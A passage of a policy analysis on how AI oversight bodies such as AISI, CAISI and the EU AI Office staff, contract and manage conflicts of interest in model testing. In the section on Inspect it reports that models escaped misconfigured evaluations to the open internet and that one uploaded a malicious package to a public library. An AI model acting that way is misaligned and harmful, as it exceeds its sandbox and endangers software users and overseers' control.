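Finally, people on tours are easy to dismiss. The 2017 law protected the Presidential Innovation Fellows programme, and GSA announced a new class in 2026, but the law did not protect the fellows themselves. WIRED, as cited by FedScoop, reported that the Trump administration dismissed some of them in February 2025, along with other probationary and short-term workers. The Commerce Department's Tech Force rules likewise let managers end a fellowship early for "administrative reasons", which could include many things.

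### How much work does a tour yield?

A simple calculation shows where tours lose time. Suppose a person stays T months and needs r months to become productive, and the post then stands empty for v months. The whole cycle lasts T + v months, of which T − r are productive:

productive share = (T − r) / (T + v)

A two-year tour with four months of learning yields 20 productive months. If the employer then takes six months to find a successor, the full cycle lasts 30 months, of which 20, or 67%, are productive. These figures are illustrative and do not describe any particular unit.

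| Example | Stay (T) | Learning (r) | Gap (v) | Productive share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-year tour, slow replacement | 12 months | 4 months | 6 months | 44% |
| Two-year tour, slow replacement | 24 months | 4 months | 6 months | 67% |
| Two-year tour, quick replacement | 24 months | 4 months | 1 month | 80% |
| Four-year stay, slow replacement | 48 months | 4 months | 6 months | 81% |
| Four-year stay, quick replacement | 48 months | 4 months | 1 month | 90% |
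| Two-year tour in a job that takes a year to learn | 24 months | 12 months | 6 months | 40% |

Cutting the gap from six months to one helps almost as much as persuading the person to stay twice as long. That should encourage a government that cannot match company salaries, because it controls its own recruiting more than its employees' other offers.

A six-month gap is realistic for the US government, where technical hiring often takes six to nine months. But a tour has a known end date, so a unit can start looking for a successor well in advance. Employees who resign from permanent jobs seldom give that much warning. This notice is the only administrative advantage of a fixed term, and a unit loses it by waiting until the post is vacant to advertise. A unit that hires early can even have the two people overlap for a few weeks, if it has the budget to pay both.

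On the same figures, a post with six-month gaps between occupants is productive 67% of the time if each person stays two years and 81% if each stays four. A two-year recruit would therefore need to do about 22% more in each productive month to match a four-year one. A rare specialist in testing AI systems for dangerous biological knowledge could easily do that if the alternative is someone without the expertise, but an ordinary web developer probably could not.

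Tours also require constant recruiting. An institute with 100 technical posts, all on two-year tours with six-month gaps between hires, would have to fill 40 of them every year. Four-year stays with the same gaps would reduce that to about 22. AISI has about 100 technical staff, so longer stays would save its interviewers a lot of time. Some of its staff presumably stay longer than two years already, so it would have fewer than 40 posts to fill each year.

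The formula counts each month as either productive or wasted, but most people improve gradually, and some slow down when they start looking for their next job. It also leaves out the time colleagues spend on training and the work lost when a project stops because nobody else understands it.

Waiting for a security clearance can also lengthen the learning time r, regardless of a person's ability. A typical new federal employee waits two to six months or more, according to the Institute for Law & AI. If the clearance arrives after the person starts, some of the tour passes before they can see classified material. The institute recommends interim clearances, which let people with no obvious problems begin work while the checks continue. It thinks agencies use them unevenly, perhaps because officials overestimate the risk that the final clearance will be denied.

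### What turnover costs, and who stays

The evidence on turnover is better for schools than for digital-service units. *Political Turnover, Bureaucratic Turnover, and the Quality of Public Services* (Akhtari, Moreira and Trucco, 2022) compares Brazilian towns where the mayor's party narrowly lost an election with towns where it narrowly won, since these should otherwise be similar. New parties replaced many more municipal employees, including school staff, than re-elected parties did. Test scores in municipal schools then fell by 0.05 to 0.08 standard deviations, enough to move a pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 47th or 48th. Scores did not fall in local schools that the municipality did not run.

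The loss is modest but real, and the comparison with other schools makes a general local problem an unlikely cause. However, a new party changes more than personnel, so staff turnover may not explain the whole effect. The Brazilian departures were also unplanned and happened together after an election. They resemble the dismissals in Washington in early 2025 more than a tour programme in which a few people leave each month on dates known in advance. A unit that hires a whole class of fellows at once faces a milder version of the same problem two years later, when they all leave together.

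The best figures on what happens after a technology tour come from the US Digital Corps. GSA (2024) reports that the corps kept 97% of its 2022 class for the full two years, and that 95% of the graduates planned to stay in career civil service jobs. In 2026 a record 71 fellows graduated, and Kuang, the corps's director, reports that 87% of them (about 62 people) were continuing in full-time government roles.

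These rates are very high, but GSA compiled them about its own programme. The 2024 figure records plans, and the 2026 figure covers only people who graduated. Neither shows how many fellows were still in government a few years later. MeriTalk reports that fellows typically serve about two and a half years in government. If that covers their whole service, many who take permanent jobs leave them fairly soon.

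FedRAMP, one of the corps's host agencies, judges companies' products against government security rules, as an AI oversight body does. GSA's administrator said that most of the FedRAMP team had some connection with the corps. A body that checks technical products can evidently build much of its workforce from people who first came on two-year terms.

However, Digital Corps fellows are at the start of their careers, and a permanent federal job may be one of their better offers. Senior AI researchers are unlikely to move into permanent government jobs at the same rate, because their former employers would pay them several times as much to come back. There seem to be no comparable public figures for the more experienced people who served in the US Digital Service and 18F. Some alumni took senior government posts, but those cases are weak evidence of what most alumni did.

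### Three departures at the top of AISI

The AI Security Institute (AISI) does not run a formal tour programme, but some of its advertisements set a minimum stay. In *Cyber Security researcher*, it asks applicants to be available for at least 24 months and at least four days a week. The American terms instead set a date for leaving. A minimum stay protects AISI from losing people before their work has justified the effort of hiring them, and leaves it free to keep the good ones. AISI must have little power to enforce the minimum, since employees can resign.

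Within about a year, AISI changed its director and lost its chief scientist and full-time chief technology officer. Oliver Ilott, the founding director, took an interim post as director general for AI at DSIT. Adam Beaumont, formerly chief AI officer at the intelligence agency GCHQ, became interim director in autumn 2025, according to Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director*. AISI was still advertising for a permanent director in June 2026.

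Jade Leung, AISI's chief technology officer, also became the prime minister's adviser on AI in August 2025 and divided her time between the two roles. She gave up both full-time roles at the end of September 2026 because of personal circumstances, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). She became AISI's vice-chair and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, alongside a part-time fellowship at Stanford.

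Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, left in 2026 after a little over two years. In *Reflections on AISI*, he gives family reasons for returning to the San Francisco Bay Area, where he planned to start a nonprofit for research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue the goals people intend. He calls AISI his favourite job so far.

None of the three appears to have left over a dispute, and higher pay would probably not have kept Irving in London. Ilott moved up to the department that houses the institute, Leung kept a formal role and Irving agreed to continue as an adviser, so their successors can still draw on much of what they know, at least for a while. Part-time advisers can answer questions, but they cannot run a research programme or settle day-to-day disagreements between teams.

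Irving's essay has evidence for and against fixed-term tours. In his first few days, officials asked him to check the technical wording of the Seoul commitments, a set of safety promises that AI companies made in May 2024, so an expert can be useful almost at once. But his job changed as he stayed. At first he spent about 80% of his advisory time on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. By the end, he spent about 80% of it advising most of AISI's research teams. A series of specialists on two-year tours might do the safety-case work well but never grow into the broader advisory role.

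He also reports that friction with the rest of government has fallen in many ways. In his account, a team that uses its freedom to produce results gets more freedom. AISI's growing freedom to hire by exception followed that pattern. This trust takes time to build. Some of it is trust in the institution, which a new chief scientist will inherit. Some is probably trust in particular people who have kept their word to particular officials, and their successors will have to earn it again.

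CAISI is less able to absorb departures. It has already lost directors to removal or resignation, and if it paid everyone its top salary, its budget would cover only about nine people for each of its six teams. In a group that small, one researcher may be the only person who knows how a test works or whom to call at a developer when the results look wrong.

### Testing, standards and enforcement

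Testing models is probably the oversight work best suited to fixed-term tours. An evaluation usually takes weeks or months, so even someone recruited for one year can complete several. Much of the method is in software, which a successor can run and inspect. New recruits may also know of attacks the existing team has not tried.

A testing institute still needs some people who stay. To learn whether models have become more dangerous since 2024, its staff must run comparable tests, and someone has to remember why an earlier team scored a doubtful answer as a success. Developers will also be more willing to share sensitive details with an evaluator they have dealt with before.

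Fixed-term tours are less suited to longer research. Irving distinguishes risks with established defences, where AISI's researchers can try to break a company's safeguards, from more speculative ones such as loss of control over AI systems, where experts disagree about the threat. He describes alignment research as a portfolio of bets, none of them especially likely to succeed. A researcher on a two-year tour may leave before anyone can tell whether a bet has succeeded. Publishing the research helps, because people elsewhere can continue it.

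Technical standards often take about three years to agree on, because companies, governments and researchers have to settle definitions, comment on drafts and compromise. An official on a two-year tour would miss either the beginning or the end, and one who missed the beginning might reopen a question the committee had already settled. Companies can send the same representative throughout. For CAISI, which helps industry write voluntary standards, a permanent official with moderate technical knowledge may be more useful in these meetings than a series of experts on short tours.

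Enforcement is the hardest work to combine with fixed-term tours. The European Commission opened its competition case over Google's shopping service in November 2010, fined the company in June 2017 and won the final appeal in September 2024. The case was unusually slow, but it shows how long enforcement against a rich company can take. Over those nearly 14 years, a post with two-year tours and six-month gaps between them would have had about six holders.

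The EU AI Office's new contract agents can stay for up to six years, which is long compared with the other programmes, but an agent who joined on the day the Google case opened would have had to leave before Google was fined. New investigators also need longer to become useful, because they have to learn the company's systems, the documents already in the file and the rules of evidence. A company under investigation therefore has a reason to delay until experienced investigators leave.

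The AI Office could still use short-term specialists for defined tasks, such as designing a test or explaining a company's training records. Permanent officials would need to be responsible for the case and understand the specialists' work well enough to defend it in court several years later.

### Keeping people, or getting them back

In November 2026 Representative James Walkinshaw, a Virginia Democrat, proposed the Keep Federal Tech Talent Act, which would give fellows a quicker path to permanent jobs. He wants to "open the door" to longer service (Newhouse, 2026, *Federal tech fellows would get an expedited path to permanent jobs*). When OPM launched Tech Force, he had earlier called it a band-aid and argued that the administration had lost critical knowledge by forcing out thousands of technologists (*Walkinshaw Statement on Trump Administration’s Band-Aid Solution to Rebuild Federal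 Tech Talent*). On 4 December he announced another bill, to rehire State Department technology experts and require a long-term plan for keeping such people, Targeted News Service reported. Both bills will lapse when this Congress ends in early January unless it passes them.

The Institute for Law & AI had already suggested a way to do much the same thing without Congress. The president could grant former Tech Force fellows "non-competitive eligibility", which alumni of the Peace Corps and some other programmes already receive. Agencies could then appoint former fellows to permanent posts they qualified for without holding a public competition. The institute prefers that the eligibility last three years, so that fellows could work in industry for a time and still return easily.

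The change would be unfair to everyone else, because it would give an advantage to people who entered through a route open to few, in some cases on a company's nomination. Tech Force's technical tests and its use of veterans' preference weaken that objection. A quicker path also helps little if a body such as CAISI has no open posts.

Mahmood proposes a Tech Force Reserve for people who will not leave their companies. Reservists would work for the government for up to 130 days a year as special government employees. He proposes this because experts hesitate to give up private income and sell their shares in technology companies. He suggests that Congress give the Pentagon $100 million to cover pay and security clearances for a pilot, though the department could start a smaller one under existing law.

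A reserve would reduce the learning time, because someone who returned every year would not have to start again. It would be especially useful in an emergency, when a government suddenly needs 20 more people who already have clearances. But it would suit the Pentagon better than a testing institute, because a reservist who still worked for a frontier company could hardly judge that company's model or see a competitor's confidential one.

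Better technical careers would address the reasons people leave permanent jobs. Where a civil service pays its highest salaries only to managers, a good engineer has to give up engineering to earn more. Representative Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, proposed separate federal job categories for computer scientists because, his office said, the lack of career paths had "stunted" the government's ability to attract and manage technical staff. That gap has since partly closed, and the Commerce Department's Tech Force rules mention a data-science category. But to keep a senior evaluator, an institute would need more than a job category. It would also need a grade that offers a director's pay without requiring the evaluator to manage a large team.

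Exchanges could spread experience among people who intend to stay. The Institute for Law & AI suggests sending some permanent officials to technology companies for one or two years and having them teach their colleagues when they return. Lending an official to a frontier developer would raise questions about independence. A safer option is an exchange between AISI and CAISI, which Britain and the United States said in September 2025 would take place. An evaluator who spent a year at the other institute would learn different methods and meet different developers without working for any of them.

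## Which procurement reforms help a body that tests AI?

An AI oversight body that cannot hire enough specialists can pay outside organisations for part of the work. Digital-service units promoted short contracts and lists of pre-approved suppliers, and AISI and CAISI already buy in similar ways. These methods work well for buying test questions, computing power and the help of study participants. They do not give the body access to an unreleased model, and they depend on staff who can tell a good test from a bad one.

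### Why large software contracts fail

Governments long bought software much as they bought bridges. Officials wrote down every requirement, companies bid for the whole job, and the winner delivered a finished system years later. The main weakness, as 18F's *De-risking Government Technology Guide* (2024) explains, is that planning takes so long that the requirements no longer match the agency's needs when it awards the contract. Users may not see the software until most of the money is spent, and the agency must then renegotiate each correction with a supplier it cannot easily replace.

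The guide opens with a claim from the Standish Group, a consultancy, that only 13% of large government technology projects succeed. Standish keeps its data private and researchers have criticised how it defines success, so the figure is weak evidence of the true failure rate.

An agency can avoid these problems by buying a finished product for a common need such as email, but many agencies then pay to customize it. 18F warns that a heavily customized product can no longer receive its maker's updates and ties the agency to one supplier. It advises buyers to check whether customizing the product would cost more than buying it, and to ask for three customers who installed it on time, within budget and to their users' satisfaction.

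### Smaller contracts and faster competitions

Modular contracting means buying a system in small, separately judged pieces. In 1996, Congress told agencies to prefer it for major computer systems and to try to award each piece within 180 days of asking for bids. HealthCare.gov, which was built under dozens of contracts, showed that someone in government also has to make the pieces fit together.

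In August 2014, the White House published the TechFAR Handbook, a guide to the Federal Acquisition Regulation (FAR), the main rulebook for federal purchasing. Without changing any law, the handbook showed which existing rules allowed agile development, in which a team releases working software every few weeks and revises its plans after watching people use it. The handbook was a response to the many contracting officers who believed that federal rules prohibited flexible software contracts.

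18F turned this advice into a standard contract. Its parent agency, GSA, recommends a short statement of objectives instead of a long list of requirements, a term of three years or less, a plan for checking quality, and payment for the supplier's time and materials. Paying this way lets the buying agency change its plans at little expense, but the supplier earns the same hourly rate for bad code as for good. The buying agency therefore needs someone who can examine the work every few weeks and end the contract if the work is poor.

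18F also set up a pool of pre-vetted suppliers in 2015. It asked bidders to build a working prototype from public food and drug data and to publish the code. It chose 16 companies at first, and agencies could hold quick competitions among them for up to $25 million of work over five years. A prototype is better evidence of skill than a written proposal, but companies had to build it at their own expense, which is easier for a firm with idle engineers.

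Later that year 18F auctioned a coding job small enough to pay for with a government purchase card. Bidding started at $3,500, and the winner bid $1. He delivered code that met the published requirements, which showed that an agency could buy a small, well-defined piece of software very quickly. The auction revealed little about the normal price of such work, because few developers could support themselves on bids that low.

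Britain's G-Cloud, which opened in 2012, is a catalogue of cloud services whose suppliers have already accepted standard terms. Public bodies spent more than £1 billion through it in about four years, roughly half with small and medium-sized firms. But many listed suppliers never made a sale, and large companies kept nearly all of the government's technology business.

American suppliers had a different complaint. Their trade associations told Congress in 2016 that 18F could advise an agency on what to buy and then compete for the work itself. The objection was self-interested but reasonable, and it applies to any unit that both gives buying advice and sells services.

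The best-known test of modular contracting at scale has gone badly. 18F helped persuade California in 2015 to break up a very large contract for a new child-welfare system. The state later abandoned much of the custom-built software for a commercial platform, and ten years after the 2015 decision its social workers were still using the old system. A single large contract might also have failed, but using smaller contracts was not enough to make the project succeed while its managers kept changing direction.

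In April 2025, President Trump ordered a rewrite of the FAR to reduce it to what the law requires and what sound purchasing needs. Agencies began using the shorter text that year through temporary waivers, before formal rule-making. The rewrite could not abolish modular contracting or the simplified procedures for smaller purchases, because acts of Congress provide for both. The limit for the smallest purchases, such as 18F's auction, rose to $15,000 in October 2025 under a separate adjustment for inflation.

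### Does the buyer need its own experts?

Eaves and Hartley conclude from 18F's history that governments need people who understand the technology they buy. They think governments should buy most of their technology but keep the ability to build it, partly because a buyer that could do the job itself can bargain harder. 18F's guide likewise tells agencies to put a full-time employee, called a product owner, in charge of each project.

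This advice comes from people who sold such expertise to agencies, but independent research supports it. Economists led by Francesco Decarolis (2020) studied American federal contracts for services and construction. They used staff surveys to measure each buying office's competence, and employee deaths to separate the effect of competence from other differences between offices. More competent offices had shorter delays, smaller cost overruns and fewer renegotiations. Cooperation within the office seemed to explain much of the effect, so hiring one expert would probably achieve little if colleagues didn't consult them.

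Expertise does not guarantee a good result. GDS and 18F had many capable engineers and still produced Verify and Login.gov. Those failures had more to do with weak demand and a seller vouching for its own product than with a lack of technical skill.

A body that tests AI needs in-house experts more than most buyers do, because flaws in what it buys are harder to notice. The public will complain if a supplier delivers a broken website, but a test that is too easy, or that a model fails only because the software around it crashes, still produces a score that looks valid.

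### What AISI buys

AISI has mostly bought specialist labour, and its early purchases were small and quick. In January 2024 its parent department awarded FutureHouse, an American research organisation, a £235,084 biology contract to test models equipped with software tools (DSIT, 2024). It did so without a competition. It also hired Pattern Labs, a security company, without a competition, for cyber evaluation and advice (DSIT, 2024). PublicTechnology reported that Pattern Labs later won another contract, worth nearly £500,000, to devise attacks on frontier systems and defences against such attacks.

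Its later contracts are larger, and more of them involved competition. The table shows how much the number of bidders varied.

| Work | Supplier | Value | Bids |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research and tests on cyber and autonomous capabilities, 2025 | Rethink Priorities UK | £5 million | 18 |
| Participants for studies of AI's effects on people, 2025 | Prolific | £5 million | 2 |
| Chemistry and biology tests, 2025 | Deloitte | £950,000 | 3 |
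| Attack testing with human experts, 2024 | Turing Innovations | £160,750 | 1, no competition |
| Review of AISI's own risk assessment methods, 2025 | SaferAI | £63,543 | 1, no competition |

DSIT's *AISI Research and Evals Partner for Cyber and Autonomous Capabilities* (2025) records that 13 of the 18 bids came from small and medium-sized organisations. DSIT ran that competition through a government purchasing system for AI, which works somewhat like G-Cloud, and gave quality 70% of the marks and price 20%. The same type of system can also be fast. DSIT chose RAND Europe for a study of AI risks to critical infrastructure two weeks after bidding closed (DSIT, 2026).

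These contracts also confirm that nobody can fully specify AI tests in advance. The Pattern Labs contract grew by half, from £195,434 to £293,151, within three months of the award. The Rethink Priorities contract is worth twice DSIT's initial estimate. DSIT's *Assisted Model Security Red Teaming with Human Experts* discloses that the Turing contract grew too. Such changes are normal in research, but they also let a supplier turn a small contract won without competition into a bigger one.

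The Prolific contract shows why even a well-staffed institute has to buy some services. An uplift study compares how well people do a task with and without an AI model's help. DSIT (2025) planned about 20 such studies, with an average of 200 participants each working for about four hours. That is roughly 16,000 hours of time from people outside the institute, not including another 20 to 40 studies of how AI affects people.

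For the chemistry and biology work, the supplier, Deloitte, writes questions and marking schemes, and finds human experts to answer the questions and grade the answers. DSIT's *AISI ChemBio* (2025) promises "detailed guidance" from AISI for each deliverable, so AISI's scientists act much like 18F's product owners. Deloitte expected to pass 9% of the contract to a subcontractor for laboratory studies.

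AISI has also paid outsiders to manage its buying. In late 2024 DSIT awarded two contracts that ended in March 2025. One, worth £2.3 million, was for administering a fund for outside evaluations, and the sum may include the cost of the evaluations (DSIT, 2025). The other, worth £1.875 million, went to the consultancy Capgemini to help contract a series of evaluation partners (DSIT, 2025). An institute can evidently lack staff to find suppliers and manage contracts, as well as staff to judge the results. DSIT published its notice about the fund almost a year after the award, too late for anyone outside to question the arrangement while it was running.

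Procurement can even substitute for hiring. AISI provides the secretariat for the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence by outside scientists. In *International Resource* (2025), DSIT sought an organisation to find, employ and pay the technical specialists who write the report. It paid £720,000 for that service.

Computing power is easier to buy because many customers want the same thing. British officials planned to spend up to £250 million on cloud computing for the AI Research Resource, a national computing pool for researchers, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement website. In 2023, ministers promised AISI priority access to that pool, though the new capacity is for the wider research community.

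### CAISI's suppliers and partners

CAISI has a supplier pool like 18F's. NIST's *Develop Evaluations and Benchmarks for Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities* (2025) names five organisations that agreed terms in advance: Battelle, Deloitte, Frontier Design Group, SecureBio and Signature Science. NIST can place orders with them for a year and extend the arrangement for up to four more years, under a $3 million ceiling. It had committed about $332,000 to SecureBio when Federal Compass published *AI Assessing Chemical and Biological Capabilities BOA*. A pool costs little until the agency places an order, which suits a centre with an uncertain budget.

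Research agreements let CAISI get help without paying for it. In March 2026 it signed one with OpenMined, a nonprofit whose software lets organisations run computations on data they cannot see. Under this type of agreement, a federal laboratory may contribute staff and equipment but no money. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (2026) describes the aim as testing AI systems while keeping the model, the data or the test confidential. If the research succeeds, a developer could let CAISI test its model without revealing the model to CAISI or seeing the test questions.

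NIST has gone further by having MITRE, a nonprofit that runs research centres for the government, operate two AI centres announced in December 2025 (MITRE, 2025). One is for manufacturing and the other is for protecting critical infrastructure from cyberattacks. NIST is investing $20 million in them, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NIST, MITRE Partner on $20m AI Centers For Manufacturing and Cybersecurity*. That is nearly twice CAISI's annual budget. An outside operator can hire without following civil service rules, but the experience its staff gain stays with the operator.

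NIST reports that CAISI has also agreed to help GSA evaluate AI models when the government buys them for USAi, a federal AI service. The agreement does not bar agencies from buying untested models.

### The EU AI Office's €9 million tender

The EU AI Office has contracted out more of its technical groundwork than AISI. In 2025 it offered contracts worth €9,080,000 in six lots, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. Five lots each cover one kind of risk, and the sixth covers software and cloud support for testing AI agents. A forum post, *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, gives the values of four lots. Subtracting those from the total leaves about €2.3 million for the other two.

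| Lot | Subject | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million |
| 2 | Cyberattacks | €2 million |
| 3 | Loss of control over AI | €1.8 million |
| 4 | Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million |
| 5 and 6 | Sociotechnical risks; software for testing agents | About €2.3 million together |

The European Commission's tender notice *Artificial Intelligence Act*, which shares its title with the law, calls for the contractors for the five risks to hold workshops with the AI Office, set thresholds for dangerous capabilities, build tests that stay private to the Commission, and brief officials on new developments. The Office can also order larger exercises as needed, such as attack testing and uplift studies.

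FAR.AI, a nonprofit research organisation, leads the consortium that won the first lot. It will work for three years with two partners, SecureBio and SaferAI, and three subcontractors, according to *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (FAR.AI Staff, 2026). FAR.AI is also a subcontractor for attack testing on the manipulation lot. The consultancy Technopolis won the work on sociotechnical risks with a group that includes the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. That work started in January 2026 (Technopolis Group, *AI safety project work the European Commission’s AI Office*, 2026), seven months before the Office's enforcement powers began.

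Spread over three years, the tender costs about €3 million a year. That would pay about 37 machine-learning specialists, ignoring pensions and office costs, if each earned the roughly €82,000 that an experienced recruit from abroad can earn with allowances. The contractors were probably available sooner, and few recruits would know both virology and AI testing. But the thresholds the contractors help to set could decide whether the Office acts against a company, and a court will expect officials to defend those thresholds. Pisonero Hernández reports that the safety unit's technical expertise is mainly in cybersecurity. The Office is therefore better placed to check contractors' work on cyberattacks than on biology.

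### Why AISI built Inspect itself

AISI wrote its own testing software, Inspect, and released it free in May 2024 for anyone to use or modify. A test in Inspect has three main parts: a set of problems, instructions for how the model should attempt them and which tools it may use, and a method of scoring the answers. Inspect records each step, so a researcher can check whether a model failed because it lacked the ability or because a tool broke. It can also confine the model's activity to an isolated computer environment.

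Isolating test environments matters because models can do harm outside them. According to The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra*, Anthropic disclosed in September 2026 that four of its models had reached the open internet during misconfigured evaluations, and that one had uploaded a malicious package to a public software library. An institute whose own engineers build and maintain test environments is more likely to notice a similar misconfiguration in a supplier's work.

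Building Inspect made sense because AISI needed the software every day, had unusual requirements and expected them to change. Releasing it also made buying tests easier, because suppliers can deliver tests that run on AISI's systems without costly conversion. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, write that several other national institutes and independent evaluators use Inspect, including in the United States. They argue that shared software lowers the cost of starting a testing company, which would gradually give governments more suppliers. However, AISI has to keep maintaining Inspect without payment from those who use it for free.

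An institute can publish its software and still keep its test questions secret. If the questions are public, they can end up in a model's training data, and the model may then score well only because it was trained on the answers.

### What a tender cannot buy

An agency can usually replace a software supplier, but only a model's developer can provide it before release. An institute can buy access to a released model, but that version usually refuses dangerous requests. CAISI's agreements with developers cover testing before release, and developers may supply models with their safeguards reduced or removed, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation signed frontier AI national security testing* (2026). CAISI signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. MeriTalk's *CAISI enters security testing agreements with Google, Microsoft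 and xAI* notes that CAISI has also renegotiated its earlier agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI.

Such access depends on goodwill and can take months. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, got OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra about a week after its release in September 2026. But it got Anthropic's Mythos five months after the model was first announced, The Next Web reports, and neither Anthropic nor the Commission has said which version it received. AISI lost early access to new American models for 17 days that autumn after the White House intervened, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write. A better contract would not have helped with ENISA's wait for Mythos or AISI's loss of access.

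Governments also use the same few specialists. SecureBio (2026) supplies biology tests to both CAISI and the EU AI Office. SaferAI belongs to the EU consortium and reviewed AISI's methods, and Deloitte works for both AISI and CAISI. Common suppliers make results easier to compare across countries, but if SecureBio overlooks a danger, CAISI and the EU AI Office may both miss it. The 18 bids for AISI's cyber contract suggest that specialists are less scarce for general research, though some bidders may not have been good enough.

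Many suppliers also work for the companies whose models governments test. In its safety reports for models released in 2025, Anthropic credits SecureBio, Deloitte and Signature Science with helping to develop its biology tests. All three belong to CAISI's pool of five suppliers. A supplier that works for both a government and an AI company may hesitate to tell the government that the company's model is dangerous, or that a test it sold to the company was too easy. It also learns things from each client that the other would like to know.

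Excluding every such supplier would leave governments with few experienced evaluators, because many gained their experience working for the companies. An institute could instead require suppliers to disclose their income from developers, bar them from testing the same model for both the institute and the developer, and have its own staff rerun a sample of their tests. Researchers who move between institutes and companies raise a related problem.

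### Build, buy or borrow for one test

Suppose an institute wants to know whether an unreleased model would help someone with little training carry out dangerous work with a virus.

| | How the institute would do it | Main advantage | Main problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| Build | Its own biologists write the questions and its engineers run them in Inspect | It can keep the questions secret and change them overnight | It needs biologists who also understand AI, and hundreds of volunteers |
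| Buy | A supplier writes questions, recruits volunteers and finds experts to grade the answers | It reaches people the institute does not employ | The supplier may also work for the developer, and its work needs checking |
| Borrow | Another agency lends scientists with security clearance, or a research partner lends software | It adds rare expertise at little cost to the institute's budget | The lender can take its people back when it needs them |

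The £950,000 that AISI agreed to pay Deloitte would cover about seven engineers for a year, at £128,000 each in salary and pension. For a single test, buying the work is probably cheaper than hiring a team of biologists. If AISI expects to repeat the test on every new model, its own staff should run it, because they will need to test at short notice and compare the results with earlier ones.

For this test, the institute could sensibly pay a supplier to recruit volunteers and draft questions, borrow a government scientist to check whether the questions cover real dangers, and run the test on its own systems. It should decide for itself, before seeing any results, what score would count as dangerous. A supplier has a reason to set that score too high if it sells to developers, or too low if it hopes for a follow-up contract from the institute.

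## Can an AI overseer hire from the companies it oversees?

A supplier that also works for an AI company may hesitate to criticise it. A government evaluator who used to work there, still owns its shares or hopes to go back may hesitate too. An AI oversight body could avoid this problem by hiring only people with no ties to the industry, but few such people know how frontier models work.

Digital-service units had a milder version of this problem. An engineer who left Google to repair a website for veterans seldom had to decide anything that mattered to Google. The main exception was procurement, since someone who advises a department on cloud hosting can favour a former employer. *The revolving door for tech officials at Trump's DHS* (Wilkinson, 2026) describes technology leaders at the Department of Homeland Security whose ties to contractors have come close to ethical and legal limits.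 But a digital-service unit had many projects, so it could usually move an engineer with a conflict of interest to a different one.

An AI oversight body has less room to do this, because its main job is judging developers and a few of them employ many of the best candidates. Jade Leung, for example, led the governance team at OpenAI before joining AISI. A recruit may also still own shares in a company whose model they will test.

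### What American law forbids

The main American rule, section 208 of the federal criminal code, forbids officials to take a substantial personal part in a "particular matter" they know will directly and predictably affect their own finances. The penalty is up to a year in prison, or up to five years for a wilful violation.

A particular matter is one that concerns specific companies or a small, identifiable group of them. A test of one developer's model almost certainly counts. A technical standard that applied only to the few frontier developers would probably count too, but a general policy on AI in schools would not.

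The Office of Government Ethics' *Conflicts of Interest Considerations* (2024) explains how the rule applies to company shares. Technology companies often pay staff in restricted stock units, promises of shares that "vest", or become the employee's property, in instalments. A conflict can begin when the employee receives the units, even if none has vested. Officials may ignore small holdings of listed shares, generally up to $15,000 where the company is directly involved, but this exemption does not cover restricted stock units or shares in an unlisted company. A spouse's or young child's shares count as the official's own.

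An official whose shares create a conflict of interest can sell them or step aside from the matter, which is called recusal. The agency can also grant a waiver if it finds the interest too small to affect the official's work. If recusal would keep the official from the main duties of the job, the agency can require the official to sell the shares.

A forced sale could bring a large tax bill, so Congress lets officials postpone the capital gains tax. They must obtain a certificate of divestiture before selling and put the money into government bonds or diversified funds within 60 days. The certificate does not cover the income tax due when stock units vest.

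Officials who sell all their holdings in a former employer still face restrictions. For a year after leaving the company, they should generally not work on a matter in which it is a party if a reasonable person would doubt their impartiality, unless an ethics official authorises it. The period is two years if the company gave them a special payment of more than $10,000 when they left for government. Section 209 separately forbids anyone but the government to pay officials for their government work.

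Officials also face limits when they leave. An official who starts negotiating for a job with a developer must step aside from matters that affect it. After leaving, officials may never represent anyone before the government on a specific case they worked on, such as the test of a particular model. For two years, they also may not do so on cases that were under their responsibility in their last year. Very senior officials face a further one-year ban on lobbying their old agency. None of these rules prevents an evaluator from joining a company the month after testing its model.

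### A researcher with unvested shares

Suppose CAISI offers a two-year post to a researcher at a listed AI company. She owns $400,000 of its shares, of which $300,000 is profit since she received them. She also has $900,000 of restricted stock units, which will vest in 12 quarterly instalments of $75,000. Assume the share price stays the same.

If she resigns, she forfeits the unvested units, and they no longer create a conflict. Units worth $600,000 would have vested in eight instalments during the two-year post. At CAISI's top advertised salary, she would earn about $394,000 over the same period. She would also have to sell her $400,000 of shares before working on matters that affect the company. If her gains are taxed at 20%, a certificate of divestiture would let her postpone paying $60,000 in tax.

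Her company might offer to vest all the units before she leaves. If it does this for everyone who resigns, the offer causes no special problem. If it does this only because she is joining the government, the two-year recusal probably applies, and she could not test the company's models at any time while in her post.

A newer option is for employees to take unpaid leave from their company and keep their stock units. In March 2026 the Justice Department approved this in principle for people joining Tech Force. The Office of Legal Counsel reasons in *Application of 18 U.S.C. § 209* (2026) that the units are not payment for government service, because the company awarded them for earlier work and they would vest in the same way during any other kind of leave.

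| Arrangement | Unvested units | Shares she owns | When she could test the company's models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resigns | Loses all $900,000 | Sells, and can postpone the tax | After one year, or sooner with permission |
| Resigns after a special early payout | Receives and sells $900,000 of shares | Sells, and can postpone the tax | After two years, when the post ends |
| Takes unpaid leave | $600,000 vests during the post | May keep them | Never, without a waiver |

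The third arrangement is the most generous to her and the least useful to CAISI. While she remains the company's employee, section 208 treats its financial interests as hers. She might also have to avoid working on its rivals' models, because a damaging finding about a competitor could benefit her employer. An ethics official would have to decide whether that effect was direct enough to bar her from the work.

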